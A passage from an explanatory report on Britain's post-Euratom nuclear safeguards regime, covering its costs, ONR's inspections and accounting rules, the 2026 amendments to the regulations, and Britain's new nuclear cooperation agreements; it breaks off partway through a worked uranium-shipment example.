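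The resulting Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations 2021 took effect on 1 April 2022. They allow ONR to recover most of its safeguards costs from operators, as the *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023) explains. The review is by the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), which had by then taken over nuclear policy from BEIS.

### What ONR has spent

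ONR has spent less than BEIS expected in the years whose figures are easiest to compare. The 2018/19 outcome in the table was £5.1 million for the project and £0.9 million for SIMRS.

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2017/18 | £1.2m | £1.2m |
| 2018/19 | £8.9m | £5.9m |
| 2024/25 | about £11m | £6.9m |
| 2025/26 | about £12m | £7.3m |

In 2018/19 the project cost a third less than BEIS had forecast. ONR underspent its overall budget by £6.3 million that year, partly because it had overestimated how many people it would recruit. ONR did not attribute the underspend to safeguards in particular, but slow recruitment would be an obvious explanation for the project's lower cost too.

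The 2020 forecast for the later years included the 20% margin. Without it, the forecast for 2025/26 would have been about £10 million, still well above what ONR spent. ONR's spending was also below the £8.6 million to £10.5 million that BEIS forecast in 2018, even though that range was in 2017 prices and costs have since risen. Accounting may explain part of the gap, because ONR's figures are for work it charges to operators and probably leave out the small holders.

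ONR is probably also using less staff time than it planned. It spent £7.3 million in 2025/26, close to what 7,242 working days would have cost at the 2020 rate. Its pay and other costs have risen since then, so the same money should buy fewer days. This suggests the safeguards function, now a "sub-directorate" of ONR, is no larger than the 30 to 35 people in the original plan and may be smaller.

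Some of the work has also disappeared. In 2025/26 ONR's inspectors completed checks that two closed power stations, Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B, no longer held any fuel. But ONR had allowed for planned closures in its 2020 estimate, so the closures explain only part of the difference.

ONR's regime now costs £2.4 million to £4.0 million a year more than Britain used to pay, if the saving on Euratom contributions is still £3.3 million to £4.9 million. The difference may be smaller, since inflation would probably have increased the contributions. BEIS had expected it to be £3.7 million to £7.2 million a year.

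Some of the saving may come from ONR inspecting less than Euratom did, rather than from greater efficiency. BEIS had assumed that ONR would inspect as much as Euratom. ONR (2022) counted 56 safeguards "interventions" in 2021/22, its first full financial year as regulator, whereas Euratom carried out some 220 inspections in Britain in 2014. However, the two bodies may count their visits differently, and an ONR intervention may cover more than a Euratom inspection.

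Safeguards cost ONR £7.3 million in 2025/26, about 7% of its total operating costs. Operators paid £7.1 million of this. The remaining £155,000 was mostly, if not entirely, the decline in the book value of the SIMRS software, which ONR did not charge to the industry because the government had already paid for it.

### What operators have spent

BEIS forecast the cost to operators much less accurately. It expected them to spend a combined £510,000 to £820,000 on the change, and another £60,000 to £100,000 a year afterwards. Most of this was for writing and following an "accountancy and control plan", a document in which each operator sets out how it keeps track of its nuclear material. Euratom had recommended such plans but had not required them.

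In the 2023 review, DESNZ asked the main operators what the 2019 Regulations had cost them. Some did not give a figure. Most of those that did estimated between £400,000 and £900,000 each over two and a half years, so one operator could have spent more than BEIS had expected the whole industry to spend on the change. BEIS had put the total cost to all businesses at £1.3 million over the period to 2027, but just four operators spending £400,000 each would exceed that, at £1.6 million.

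The two sets of figures may not cover the same costs. ONR's fees began in April 2022, about halfway through the period, and DESNZ could not tell whether operators had included them. BEIS had expected EDF and Springfields to pay an average of about £900,000 a year each in fees, so fees alone could have put either operator at the top of the range. The estimates also came from a short questionnaire, and DESNZ did not audit them.

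Other evidence suggests that BEIS underestimated the work. Operators complained that the accountancy and control plans took up a lot of staff time and that ONR wanted more detail than they had expected. Some had taken money from other programmes to meet the new duties. No operator identified a specific economic benefit from the regulations, although the review found the regime broadly successful in meeting its aims. DESNZ concluded that the cost to business might exceed £1.3 million, and expected a fees review, due by April 2027, to make the cost clearer.

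### Costs that the forecasts left out

The £63 million covers only safeguards. BEIS excluded research, nuclear safety, transport and waste from the assessment, so the figure does not include anything Britain lost by leaving Euratom's research programmes.

It also leaves out most of the government's own work. ONR's £27.6 million included the time its specialists spent advising BEIS on the law and the international negotiations. But BEIS did not count its own officials, the diplomats who negotiated with the IAEA and the supplier countries, or the lawyers who drafted the Act and regulations. BEIS also did not list the payment Britain later agreed to make for Euratom's inspection equipment.

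At ONR's rate of £980 a day, for example, 20 officials working full-time on the exit from Euratom for three years would cost about £13 million, nearly half of ONR's transition budget. The government has not said how many people did this work, so the actual cost could be well above or below this figure.

BEIS's calculation also assumed an orderly exit, with a transition period until December 2020 and uninterrupted nuclear trade afterwards. It put no value on the risk of a late supply agreement, or on any extra stocks and legal advice that companies bought as a precaution.

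## How the British safeguards regime works and how it has performed

ONR enforces *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, which took effect when Euratom's rules stopped applying. The regulations kept most of Euratom's reporting system, including its forms for describing a plant, so operators continued to supply much the same information, but to a new inspectorate. Their main new duty was to write a plan for controlling their nuclear material. In July 2026 the government changed several deadlines and began to replace Euratom's forms with the IAEA's.

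### From a plant's design to the IAEA's accounts

An operator's duties start before it has any nuclear material. It must send ONR preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant, the final design at least 200 days before construction starts, and a description of the finished plant at least 200 days before the first material arrives. Early notice helps because cameras and sampling points are much easier to fit in before construction. The forms cover the plant's layout, its processes, the quantities of material it will handle and where staff will measure them. ONR passes the information to the IAEA, which uses it to decide whether and how to inspect the plant.

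The operator must also write an accountancy and control plan, which covers how staff will measure nuclear material, record its movements and take stock. Existing operators had until 30 January 2021 to submit one, and the operator of a new plant must submit one at least 200 days before material arrives. ONR may approve all or part of a plan, and the operator then needs ONR's written consent to change the approved part.

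Operators must follow their own plans. If a plan says that two people will check the number on every can, for example, an operator that sends only one person breaks the regulations, unless ONR has already agreed in writing that the point is unlikely to matter. Because each operator writes procedures to suit its own material, a single set of regulations can cover both Sellafield and a university laboratory. The regime therefore depends heavily on how good the plans are.

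Once a plant is running, its operator sends ONR an inventory change report within 15 days of the end of each month. The report lists everything that has entered or left each material balance area. If nothing has moved, the operator must still file a report and carry the old balance forward. Reactor operators must also calculate how much uranium their fuel has used up and how much plutonium it has produced.

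Operators take a physical inventory, or stocktake, every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the last one. They give ONR at least 40 days' notice so that inspectors can attend. Within 15 days of the stocktake they send a list of every batch they found and a report comparing it with the accounts. An operator must report at once if it thinks it has lost material, or if it finds that a container or barrier has changed so that somebody could remove material without permission.

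ONR's accountants then convert the checked reports to the IAEA's format and send them to Vienna. In 2025 they sent more than a thousand reports containing about 500,000 lines of data. If an operator uses all of its 15 days, ONR has about 15 days left before the IAEA's deadline.

### A worked material balance

*The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* define the "book inventory" as the last physical inventory plus or minus every change since. If a store starts the year with 100.0 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20.0 and ships 15.0, its book inventory is 105.0 kilograms. If staff then find 104.8 kilograms at the stocktake, the store is 0.2 kilograms short of its book inventory.

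| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100.0 |
| Received | + 20.0 |
| Shipped | − 15.0 |
| Book inventory | 105.0 |
| Found at the stocktake | 104.8 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.2 |

Any plant that handles powders or liquids will have some "material unaccounted for", because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment, so the term does not necessarily mean theft. The operator and ONR have to judge whether 0.2 kilograms is more than measurement error would produce.

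If each of the four measured quantities has a standard error of 0.1%, the errors are 0.100, 0.020, 0.015 and 0.105 kilograms. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.100² + 0.020² + 0.015² + 0.105²) ≈ 0.15 kg

The gap of 0.2 kilograms is about 1.4 times this combined error. Even if nobody had lost or taken anything, the error alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one year in six, so ONR would have little reason for alarm.

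The same gap would be much more worrying with better instruments. If the standard error of each measurement were 0.02%, the combined error would be about 0.03 kilograms, and the gap would be almost seven times that. Measurement error could not plausibly explain such a gap, so staff would have to look for a wrong entry, material left in the pipework or a theft. If the plutonium is in sealed, numbered cans, staff can count the cans, and they must explain any missing can, however small.

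The calculation assumes that the errors are random, but some are systematic. For example, a scale may always read slightly high. If the store weighs everything on that scale, the error almost disappears from the balance, because it inflates both the book inventory and the stocktake. But if the store uses the scale only for receipts, a reading 0.1% too high adds 20 grams to the gap every year, or 200 grams over a decade. Random errors of the same size would typically add up to only about 63 grams, because they would partly cancel out. The 2019 Regulations therefore require operators to record estimates of both kinds of error.

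The operator and ONR also need to know how much the missing amount would matter if somebody had taken it. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. Its *Safeguards Glossary* sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium, so the store's missing 0.2 kilograms is one fortieth of a significant quantity. For low-enriched uranium, the figure is 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235. If the store held uranium enriched to 5%, the missing 0.2 kilograms would contain only 10 grams of uranium-235, and a significant quantity would be 1.5 tonnes of the material.

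Measurement error is a bigger problem at a large plant. If the plant processes 2,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the combined error is 0.5% of that, the error is 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity. A yearly balance could not reliably reveal the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb, so inspectors at such plants also need seals, cameras and more frequent checks. A small gap can also matter if it recurs in the same direction, since 0.2 kilograms a year would add up to 8 kilograms after 40 years.

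### ONR's findings in 2025

In 2025 ONR was responsible for 67 material balance areas and more than 130 small holders, which can apply to send fewer reports. It carried out 20 on-site inspections and 11 formal assessments of documents, and checked all the accounting reports. A "green" rating means that ONR took no formal action, and an "amber" rating means that it asked the operator to improve.

| ONR's work in 2025 | Total | Green | Amber |
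|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Assessments of design information | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Assessments of accountancy and control plans | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Assessments of small holders' documents | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The inspections went well, but both of the accountancy and control plans that ONR assessed fell short, more than four years after operators first had to submit them. ONR was content with how the operators were correcting the shortfalls. Two plans are too few to judge the rest, particularly since ONR chooses what to assess according to risk. But operators complained in the 2023 review that ONR wanted more detail than they expected, so ONR and the operators may still disagree about what a good plan contains.

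The IAEA made 31 inspections in Britain that year, all at the four facilities it had selected. ONR made fewer across the whole country. According to ONR, the IAEA was satisfied at its annual review that ONR was meeting Britain's international obligations effectively.

The remaining problem is that records at British sites differ from the accounts that ONR sends to the IAEA, and ONR is still helping the agency to understand why. ONR says the figures change when its staff convert domestic reports to the agency's format, because the 2019 Regulations and the agreement with the IAEA have different reporting requirements.

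If that is the whole explanation, no material is missing. But the IAEA receives the accounts so that its inspectors can compare them with what they find at a site. When the two differ because of the conversion, inspectors must work out its effect before they can tell whether anything else is wrong. ONR does not give the size of the differences, so it is hard to tell how much extra work this causes.

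ONR has been doing fewer formal checks than when it started. It counted 56 safeguards interventions in the 2021/22 financial year, compared with 31 inspections and assessments in total in 2025. Part of the fall may come from a different way of counting. ONR also had more new documents to examine in 2021, because it had just received every operator's first accountancy and control plan.

### The new plutonium store at Sellafield

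The IAEA will soon have to change what it inspects at Sellafield. The site's operator plans to take plutonium cans out of their current stores, repackage or treat the contents in a new Sellafield Retreatment Plant, and then keep them long-term in the Sellafield Product and Residue Store. If plutonium moved from a store the IAEA had selected for inspection to one it had not, routine international inspection of that plutonium would end even though the government had not withdrawn it from safeguards.

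To prevent this, the IAEA will designate the Product and Residue Store when the retreatment plant starts operating in 2028. That should maintain the agency's coverage, but the plan includes no commitment to extend it to the rest of the British stock as more plutonium moves to the newer store.

Accounting for the plutonium will also become harder during the move. Once workers open the sealed cans and treat the contents, they will have to weigh and sample the plutonium again, which will introduce measurement errors into the material balance.

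### Why ONR inspects less than Euratom did

Euratom made about 220 inspections in Britain in 2014, eleven times as many as ONR made in 2025. The IAEA's 31 visits do not make up the difference, because the agency also inspected in Britain in 2014.

Euratom safeguards covered more than 100 British facilities and other holders, so 220 inspections a year averaged about two for each, although large plants would have had many more than small ones. At 20 inspections a year, ONR would need more than three years to visit each of its 67 accounting areas once, assuming each inspection covered one area and none went to small holders.

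The number of visits is a crude measure because inspections can vary widely in length. Days on site would be a better measure, but the published figures are not directly comparable. BEIS estimated Britain's share of Euratom's inspection days but not the number of days, and ONR's planned working days include accountancy and other desk work.

There was also less to inspect by 2025, because Sellafield had stopped reprocessing spent fuel and several power stations had closed. Reprocessing plants need a lot of inspection because they handle plutonium in solution, which can't be counted item by item. These changes would have reduced Euratom's visits too, but probably not by about 91%.

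ONR argues that it can make fewer visits because it can choose them better. Its enforcement policy and the government's code for regulators require it to concentrate on the most serious risks and act in proportion to them. Its accountants examine every accounting report, and inspectors use the results to decide where to go. Some inspections test a whole system, such as the way a plant measures or tracks its material. If the system is sound, ONR has more reason to trust thousands of records it has not checked individually.

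ONR's safeguards inspectors can also use information from its safety and security inspectors. For example, a safety inspector who notices that a plant keeps poor records can tell a safeguards colleague. Euratom had no comparable source of information inside British plants. In 2025, ONR carried out several joint inspections so that inspectors from different branches could share what they knew and operators did not have to host separate visits.

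This is a reasonable way to find careless operators, but it is weaker against deliberate deception. Somebody who steals material will try to alter the accounts so that they look normal, and normal accounts are less likely to prompt a targeted visit. ONR's description of its 2025 inspections covers the operators' records, stocktakes, designs and control systems, but does not mention inspectors measuring or sampling nuclear material themselves, as Euratom's inspectors did. Independent measurement may therefore be much rarer than before 2021 at sites that the IAEA does not select.

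### Does the regime match Euratom's?

The Withdrawal Agreement requires Britain to have a regime with the same effectiveness and coverage as Euratom's. In June 2026 the energy minister, Katie White, told MPs that the government had designed the 2019 Regulations to be as effective as Euratom's regime (Hansard, *Draft Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, 2026). Greg Smith, for the Conservatives, said the 2023 review had found that the new regime matched the level of safeguards Britain had under Euratom.

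The review's survey cannot support such a strong conclusion. When DESNZ asked how successful the regulations had been, 55% of respondents answered "moderately" and 33% "very". These percentages would fit a group of nine people, with five giving the first answer and three the second. In a group that small, one person changing their answer would move a percentage by 11 points.

The survey also measured opinion. Operators can tell whether the rules are clear and ONR's staff are competent, but they are poorly placed to judge whether ONR would catch an operator hiding something. DESNZ could have compared the two inspectorates more directly, for example by how often each found errors in operators' accounts or how much of the stock each measured independently.

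The IAEA's satisfaction is better evidence because its inspectors work in British plants and receive ONR's reports. But the agency was judging whether Britain met its obligations to the IAEA, a lower standard than Euratom's.

Britain can reasonably claim broad safeguards coverage. Every civil holder of nuclear material has duties under the 2019 Regulations unless it qualifies for an exemption, and ONR receives accounts from both small and large sites. The one gap is that ONR has no legal power to provide safeguards in the British overseas territories covered by the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. DESNZ paused its work on the problem during 2025 and resumed it in November. The territories have no nuclear industry, so the practical risk is small.

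The regime's effectiveness is more doubtful, because Britain has probably matched Euratom on paperwork but not on physical checking. British accounting rules are at least as demanding as Euratom's were, since operators must now write control plans and follow them. But ONR visits sites much less often than Euratom did, and little public evidence shows that its targeting makes up for this. ONR does find faults, as its four amber ratings in 2025 show, but nobody outside it can tell how many it misses.

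### The July 2026 amendments

The 2023 review recommended changes to the regulations, and the government consulted on a draft between August and October 2025. The government received 13 responses, eight from site operators. It published its conclusions in April 2026 in *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026) and laid the amending regulations before Parliament on the same day.

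The 2026 amendments to the safeguards regulations caused little controversy. UK Parliament's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026) shows that neither of the committees that examine such legislation raised a concern. Jamie Stone, the Liberal Democrat MP whose constituency includes Dounreay, called the changes "diligent housekeeping". They took effect on 10 July.

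#### New forms

The largest change is to the forms operators use to describe their plants. Britain had kept Euratom's "basic technical characteristics" questionnaires as a temporary measure and is now adopting the IAEA's "design information questionnaires". The government hopes that international forms will make it easier to work with partners such as the United States. The forms should also help a company that wants to build the same reactor in several countries.

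Operators asked for more time because they would have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and collect information that their safeguards teams did not hold. The government extended the changeover from two years to three. ONR's *Technical Assessment Guide Safeguards* sets out the timetable:

- Until 9 July 2027, existing plants report design changes on the old forms, while new plants use the IAEA's.
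- For the following two years, all plants report design changes on the IAEA's forms.
- By July 2029, every plant must have submitted its design information on the appropriate IAEA form, even if nothing has changed.

In the Lords debate on 23 June, the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell asked how ONR would stop accounting anomalies from falling between the two systems while both sets of forms were in use. The minister replied that operators had a longer transition and that ONR would work closely with them. Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) republishes Hansard's text of the debate.

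The danger is smaller than Russell suggested, because the new forms describe plants, not stocks of nuclear material, which operators will still report in the same units and through the same accounting systems. For the same reason, the new forms will probably not fix the mismatch between site records and the IAEA's accounts, which arises when ONR converts the accounting reports.

#### New deadlines

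The old rules gave operators 30 days to report a change to a plant's design. Britain also had 30 days to tell the IAEA, so an operator could use the whole period and leave ONR no time to check the information. For exports, operators had to notify ONR only seven days before packing, but ONR had to tell the IAEA at least ten days before the material left the last British facility. An operator that packed and shipped a consignment on the same day could meet its deadline and still make ONR three days late.

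| Event | Operator's deadline before July 2026 | Operator's deadline now | IAEA's deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to a plant's design | 30 days after the change | 23 days after the change | 30 days after the change |
| Export | 7 days before packing | 13 days before packing | 10 days before it leaves |
| Import | 4 days before unpacking | 7 days before unpacking | 2 days before unpacking |

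The government had first proposed deadlines of 15 days for design changes, 15 for exports and nine for imports. It relaxed all three after operators objected that they needed time for internal approvals. Greg Smith asked White whether the operators now agreed to the revised deadlines. She said the government had extended the timelines and received "clear feedback", but she did not say that the operators agreed.

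#### Records for 30 years

Operators must now keep their accounting and operating records for 30 years, up from five, which should help investigators trace a discrepancy that builds up slowly. If a store lost 0.2 kilograms of plutonium a year, five years of records would show a loss of one kilogram, but 30 years would show a loss of six, in a pattern very unlikely to be due to chance.

The rule applies only to records that operators still had when the amendments took effect, so its full benefit will take decades to arrive. Russell pointed out that keeping computer records readable for so long is difficult because machines and software become obsolete.

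#### Offences missing since 2019

The amendments also made it an offence for operators to break "particular safeguard provisions", which are rules that ONR can impose on an individual plant. These might specify where staff must measure material or which changes they must announce in advance. The 2019 Regulations required operators to obey these rules but omitted to make breaking them an offence.

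The gap mattered most at the plants the IAEA inspects. The agency agrees detailed requirements for each plant, and ONR can use particular safeguard provisions to make them binding on the operator. Until July 2026, ONR could not prosecute an operator simply for breaking one of these provisions. Russell asked why the gap had lasted seven years. The minister answered that closing it needed a statutory instrument. This did not explain the delay.

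ONR treats prosecution as a last resort, so the omission may have made little difference in practice. ONR can now also amend or withdraw a particular safeguard provision that no longer suits a plant, which the original regulations did not allow.

It is also a new offence for an operator to change a plant from one type to another, such as from a fuel factory to a store, without declaring the change. Operators must tell ONR as soon as they decide on the change, and send the final design at least 200 days before work starts. The consultation draft would have applied the same procedure to changes in a plant's capacity or maximum stock. The government narrowed the requirement after operators asked what counted as "repurposing".

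Operators no longer have to send a special safeguards report when they find more material than they expected. They must still tell ONR through its general system for reporting incidents, because an unexplained gain, though less alarming than a loss, can mean that earlier accounts were wrong.

ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026) announced revised instructions for inspectors and operators in August. DESNZ has deferred some harder questions, including how to account for waste, to its next review of the regulations, due in 2028.

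#### The annual safeguards report

The 2019 Regulations originally required ONR to report every year on how it had run the regime. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2022* and the reports for the next three years all cite Regulation 41(2) for this duty. The consultation draft of *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) would delete Regulation 41. Every respondent who answered the question about the proposed removals agreed with them, and in April 2026 the government said it would go ahead with them all.

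The legal duty to publish a separate safeguards report has therefore probably ended. ONR may continue to publish one voluntarily, and it still produces a general annual report on all its work. But ONR disclosed the two inadequate control plans and the mismatch with the IAEA's accounts in the separate report. Without it, the EU would find it harder to judge whether Britain is keeping its promise of equivalence.

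## The new nuclear supply agreements

Foreign suppliers wanted Britain to have a working inspectorate and to make treaty promises about what it would do with their uranium, equipment and technology. Euratom had made most of those promises on behalf of all its members. To keep trading after 2020, Britain signed new nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States, Canada, Australia and Euratom, and amended an older one with Japan.

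### Which trade needs a treaty

Most countries will trade in nuclear goods without a nuclear cooperation agreement, according to the UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024). British exporters need a licence either way. If no agreement covers an export, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero may ask the receiving government for a written assurance about that export.

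As critics of the exit had warned, a few important suppliers, including the United States, Canada and Australia, will not engage in nuclear trade without a cooperation agreement. The American requirement covers reactors, major parts and fuel. Separate American rules, known as Part 810, control know-how, which is easier to share with countries on an approved list. That list largely matches the countries that have cooperation agreements. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission says Canada's policy covers equipment and technology as well as nuclear material.

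These suppliers lose physical control of their goods once they ship them. A treaty gives them a say over later steps that could bring the material closer to a weapon, such as enriching it to a high level, extracting plutonium, or selling it to a third country.

When Euratom's rules stopped applying in Britain, the country lost the use of Euratom's agreements with the United States (1996), Canada (1959), Australia (2011) and Japan. It also lost some that mattered less for trade, such as the one with Ukraine. Britain still had its own treaties with Australia (1979) and Japan (1998), but the treaty with Japan relied on Euratom's inspectors.

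### The United States

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets the rules for US nuclear cooperation agreements, known as "123 agreements". *Status of US-UK 123 Agreement Regarding Nuclear Trade* (2019), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the US–Euratom agreement and a 1958 Act had served in place of a separate agreement with each of Euratom's 28 members. Britain therefore needed its own agreement with the US once it left Euratom.

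The State Department negotiates the text with technical help from the Department of Energy, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its view. The president must then determine in writing that the agreement will promote American defence and security and will not put them at unreasonable risk. Next, the text goes to Congress for 90 days of "continuous session", 30 for consultation and 60 for formal review. If the agreement contains all the conditions in the Act, it can take effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The president can veto the resolution, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both houses.

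Richard Harrington, the British minister, could call approval a formality because Britain only needed Congress not to block the agreement. But the timing was risky, because breaks of more than three days do not count towards the 90-day review, and the count starts again when a Congress ends. If the president had sent the agreement in November 2018, Congress could not have finished its review before Britain's planned exit in March 2019.

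President Trump sent the US-UK agreement to Congress in May 2018, the month the two governments signed it. Part of the American government shut down that December, as Lord Hutton had feared, but by then Congress had had the agreement for seven months. The British procedure was quicker. UK Parliament's *Agreement, done at Washington on 4 May 2018* (2018) shows that it ran from 12 November to 17 December. The US Department of State's *Nuclear energy* (2020) records that the agreement took effect on 31 December 2020.

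The agreement, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Cooperation in Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2018), bans the use of American goods for nuclear explosives or any military purpose. The ban covers submarine reactors and depleted uranium munitions, but a military base may draw power from an ordinary grid supplied by American-fuelled reactors.

Each side allows the other to enrich uranium up to 20% uranium-235, far above the level in ordinary reactor fuel, and higher enrichment requires written conditions. Britain may reprocess American material at Sellafield, though this permission is of little use now that Sellafield no longer reprocesses fuel. Britain may store separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium from American supplies only at sites on a list it has given Washington. It needs consent to send American goods to another country, but the two governments exchange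 lists of approved destinations for equipment and for material that has not been in a reactor.

Under the agreement, the United States could also inspect British plants itself if the IAEA stopped applying safeguards in Britain and the two governments had not agreed on an adequate substitute. It could review the plants' design, demand their records, and send its own staff to take measurements. Britain would have the same rights in the United States.

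If Britain breaks the main conditions of their agreement, the United States may stop cooperating. It can demand the return of the goods it supplied only in more extreme cases, such as if they were used in a nuclear test or if Britain's agreement with the IAEA ended without a replacement. The United States would then have to pay Britain the goods' market value.

### Canada and Australia

Britain signed its agreement with Canada in Ottawa on 2 November 2018. Three weeks later, officials signed an administrative arrangement that sets out how the regulators carry out the treaty (Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, *Canada and the UK sign a new administrative arrangement for nuclear cooperation*, 2018).

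Britain's treaty with Canada, published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2023), took effect on 31 December 2020. It covers tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the equipment for handling it. Canada must consent before Britain enriches Canadian uranium to 20% or more. Reprocessing is allowed if it is under safeguards and part of a nuclear energy programme that Britain has described to Canada. If Britain breaks the agreement, Canada may, after consulting Britain about a remedy, stop supplies and demand the return of what it has sent.

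Australia's agreement, signed on 21 August 2018, is stricter on reprocessing. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Cooperation in the peaceful uses of Nuclear Energy* (2018) requires Britain to get Australia's written consent before reprocessing Australian material, and to consult Australia while planning any new enrichment or reprocessing project that would involve the material. Australia also gives Britain a list of the countries to which Britain may send the material and what those countries may do with it.

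The Australian agreement bans military naval propulsion as well as weapons. The AUKUS project, under which Britain and the United States are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, therefore has to rely on other agreements for its reactors and fuel.

### Japan

Britain kept its 1998 nuclear agreement with Japan and changed it in two steps. The agreement required Japanese nuclear material in Britain to be under both Euratom and IAEA safeguards, which was no longer possible once Euratom's inspectors had left.

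The two governments first made a temporary arrangement by exchanging diplomatic notes, which BEIS reported to MPs in February 2019. In the notes, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published, Japan agreed to accept Britain's domestic safeguards regime and its new agreement with the IAEA as replacements. The arrangement would start when the IAEA agreement did and last until a formal amendment took effect.

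A protocol formally amending the treaty followed on 16 December 2020. The Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy's *Amending Protocol to UK-Japan Nuclear Cooperation Agreement (NCA)* (2020), a letter from the minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, described the protocol's policy changes as minor. The Japanese parliament approved the protocol in June 2021, and it took effect on 1 September, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Exchange of Diplomatic Notes for the Entry into Force of the Protocol* (2021). Until then, the temporary notes had supported the treaty for eight months.

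The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Agreement* (2023) removes the references to Euratom from Britain's 1998 agreement with Japan and extends the agreement to cover technology. It also widens each side's right to stop cooperating and demand its goods back. Japan has that right if Britain sets off a nuclear device made with Japanese supplies, while Britain has it if Japan sets off any nuclear device. The difference reflects Britain's status as a nuclear-weapon state. The protocol lasts as long as the 1998 agreement.

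### Euratom

BEIS announced the agreement with Euratom on 24 December 2020, a week before Euratom's rules stopped applying in the UK. It is separate from the trade deal Britain and the EU reached that day, according to the UK government's *UK-Euratom nuclear cooperation agreement* (2020). The treaty was to take effect on the first day of the month after both sides had completed their procedures, so it could not start before 1 January 2021.

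The agreement between Britain and Euratom, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Cooperation on the Safe and Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (2021), bans any military use. Enrichment to 20% or more needs consent, and reprocessing must follow a programme agreed by both sides. Britain needs Euratom's consent to pass equipment and technology on to a country that is not on an approved list. It needs consent to pass on nuclear material only where the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, require it.

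Some clauses go beyond trade. Neither side may lower its nuclear safety standards below those they shared at the end of 2020. Britain may not use the agreement to frustrate Euratom's common supply policy. Concern for that policy also led the EU to keep an owner's powers over its members' material in Britain.

The agreement also makes continued cooperation depend on the "mutually satisfactory" working of both sides' safeguards and requires inspections that let each authority draw independent conclusions. If ONR's inspections become too weak, the EU can therefore object under this agreement as well as under the Withdrawal Agreement's promise of equivalence. Unresolved disputes go to three arbitrators, who do not have to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. This arrangement is closer to Theresa May's red line on the court's jurisdiction than the Withdrawal Agreement was.

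### How long the agreements last

| Partner | Signed | In force | Duration | Ordinary way to end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 May 2018 | 31 December 2020 | 30 years | One year's notice at any time |
| Australia | 21 August 2018 | Once Euratom's rules had ended | At least 30 years | One year's notice, after the first 30 years |
| Canada | 2 November 2018 | 31 December 2020 | 30 years, then ten at a time | Six months' notice before a period ends |
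| Japan (protocol) | 16 December 2020 | 1 September 2021 | As long as the 1998 agreement | By ending the 1998 agreement |
| Euratom | December 2020 | First day of the month after both sides completed their procedures | 30 years, then ten at a time | Six months' notice before a period ends |

The American agreement is the easiest of the four new ones to leave. Either government can end it with a year's notice without alleging a breach, whereas Canada, Australia and Euratom are committed for 30 years unless a serious problem arises. A year would leave Britain little time to negotiate a replacement and get it through Congress. Britain's access to American nuclear goods is therefore less secure than the agreement's 30-year term suggests, although the United States has a strong commercial reason to keep the agreement.

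### How material carries obligations

A supplier's conditions stay with its uranium throughout the fuel cycle. The nuclear industry calls these conditions "obligations", and British operators record them with letters in the accounts they send to ONR. "A" stands for material under the American agreement, "C" for the Canadian and "S" for the Australian. Canadian uranium enriched in the United States gets a "D", because both countries' conditions apply to it, and Australian uranium enriched there gets a "T". "P" covers other material supplied for peaceful use only. "N" covers material with no supplier's conditions, though British safeguards still apply to it.

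Uranium atoms from Canada and Australia are identical, so nobody can tell them apart once a plant has mixed them. The accounts therefore track quantities. If a plant enriches 100 tonnes of Canadian uranium together with 300 tonnes from elsewhere, a quarter of the product and a quarter of the waste count as Canadian. The same rule applies to plutonium. If 60% of the uranium in a reactor's fuel is American and the fuel produces 200 kilograms of plutonium, American conditions apply to 120 kilograms of it.

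With official approval, companies can also swap obligations between two equal batches. For example, a company may hold uranium under a Canadian obligation in Britain but need it at a plant abroad. If the plant has another batch of the same quantity and quality, the company can swap the obligations instead of shipping the uranium. It cannot normally move the Canadian obligation from enriched uranium to the same weight of depleted uranium, because depleted uranium is far less useful.

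This system limits how much material Britain can use for weapons, but it does not track individual atoms. After a swap, Canadian atoms could in theory end up in a defence programme while Canada's conditions applied to other uranium in a civil store. The swap would not weaken Canada's protection against proliferation, since Britain would still have to keep an equal amount of equally useful uranium in civil use. But a supplier cannot stop its exports from freeing up Britain's unrestricted uranium for defence.

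### One batch of Canadian uranium

Suppose a Canadian company sends 100 tonnes of natural uranium to the enrichment plant at Capenhurst, already in the gaseous form that centrifuges need. The plant raises the uranium-235 content from 0.711% to 4.5%, and the depleted uranium left over contains 0.25%. The weight of enriched uranium is:

100 × (0.711 − 0.25) ÷ (4.5 − 0.25) ≈ 10.8 tonnes

The other 89.2 tonnes is depleted uranium. The owner then sells the enriched uranium to a power company in the EU.

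| Step | Canada | Britain | Euratom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment to Capenhurst | Exchanges written notices with Britain | Importer needs a licence from ONR | No role |
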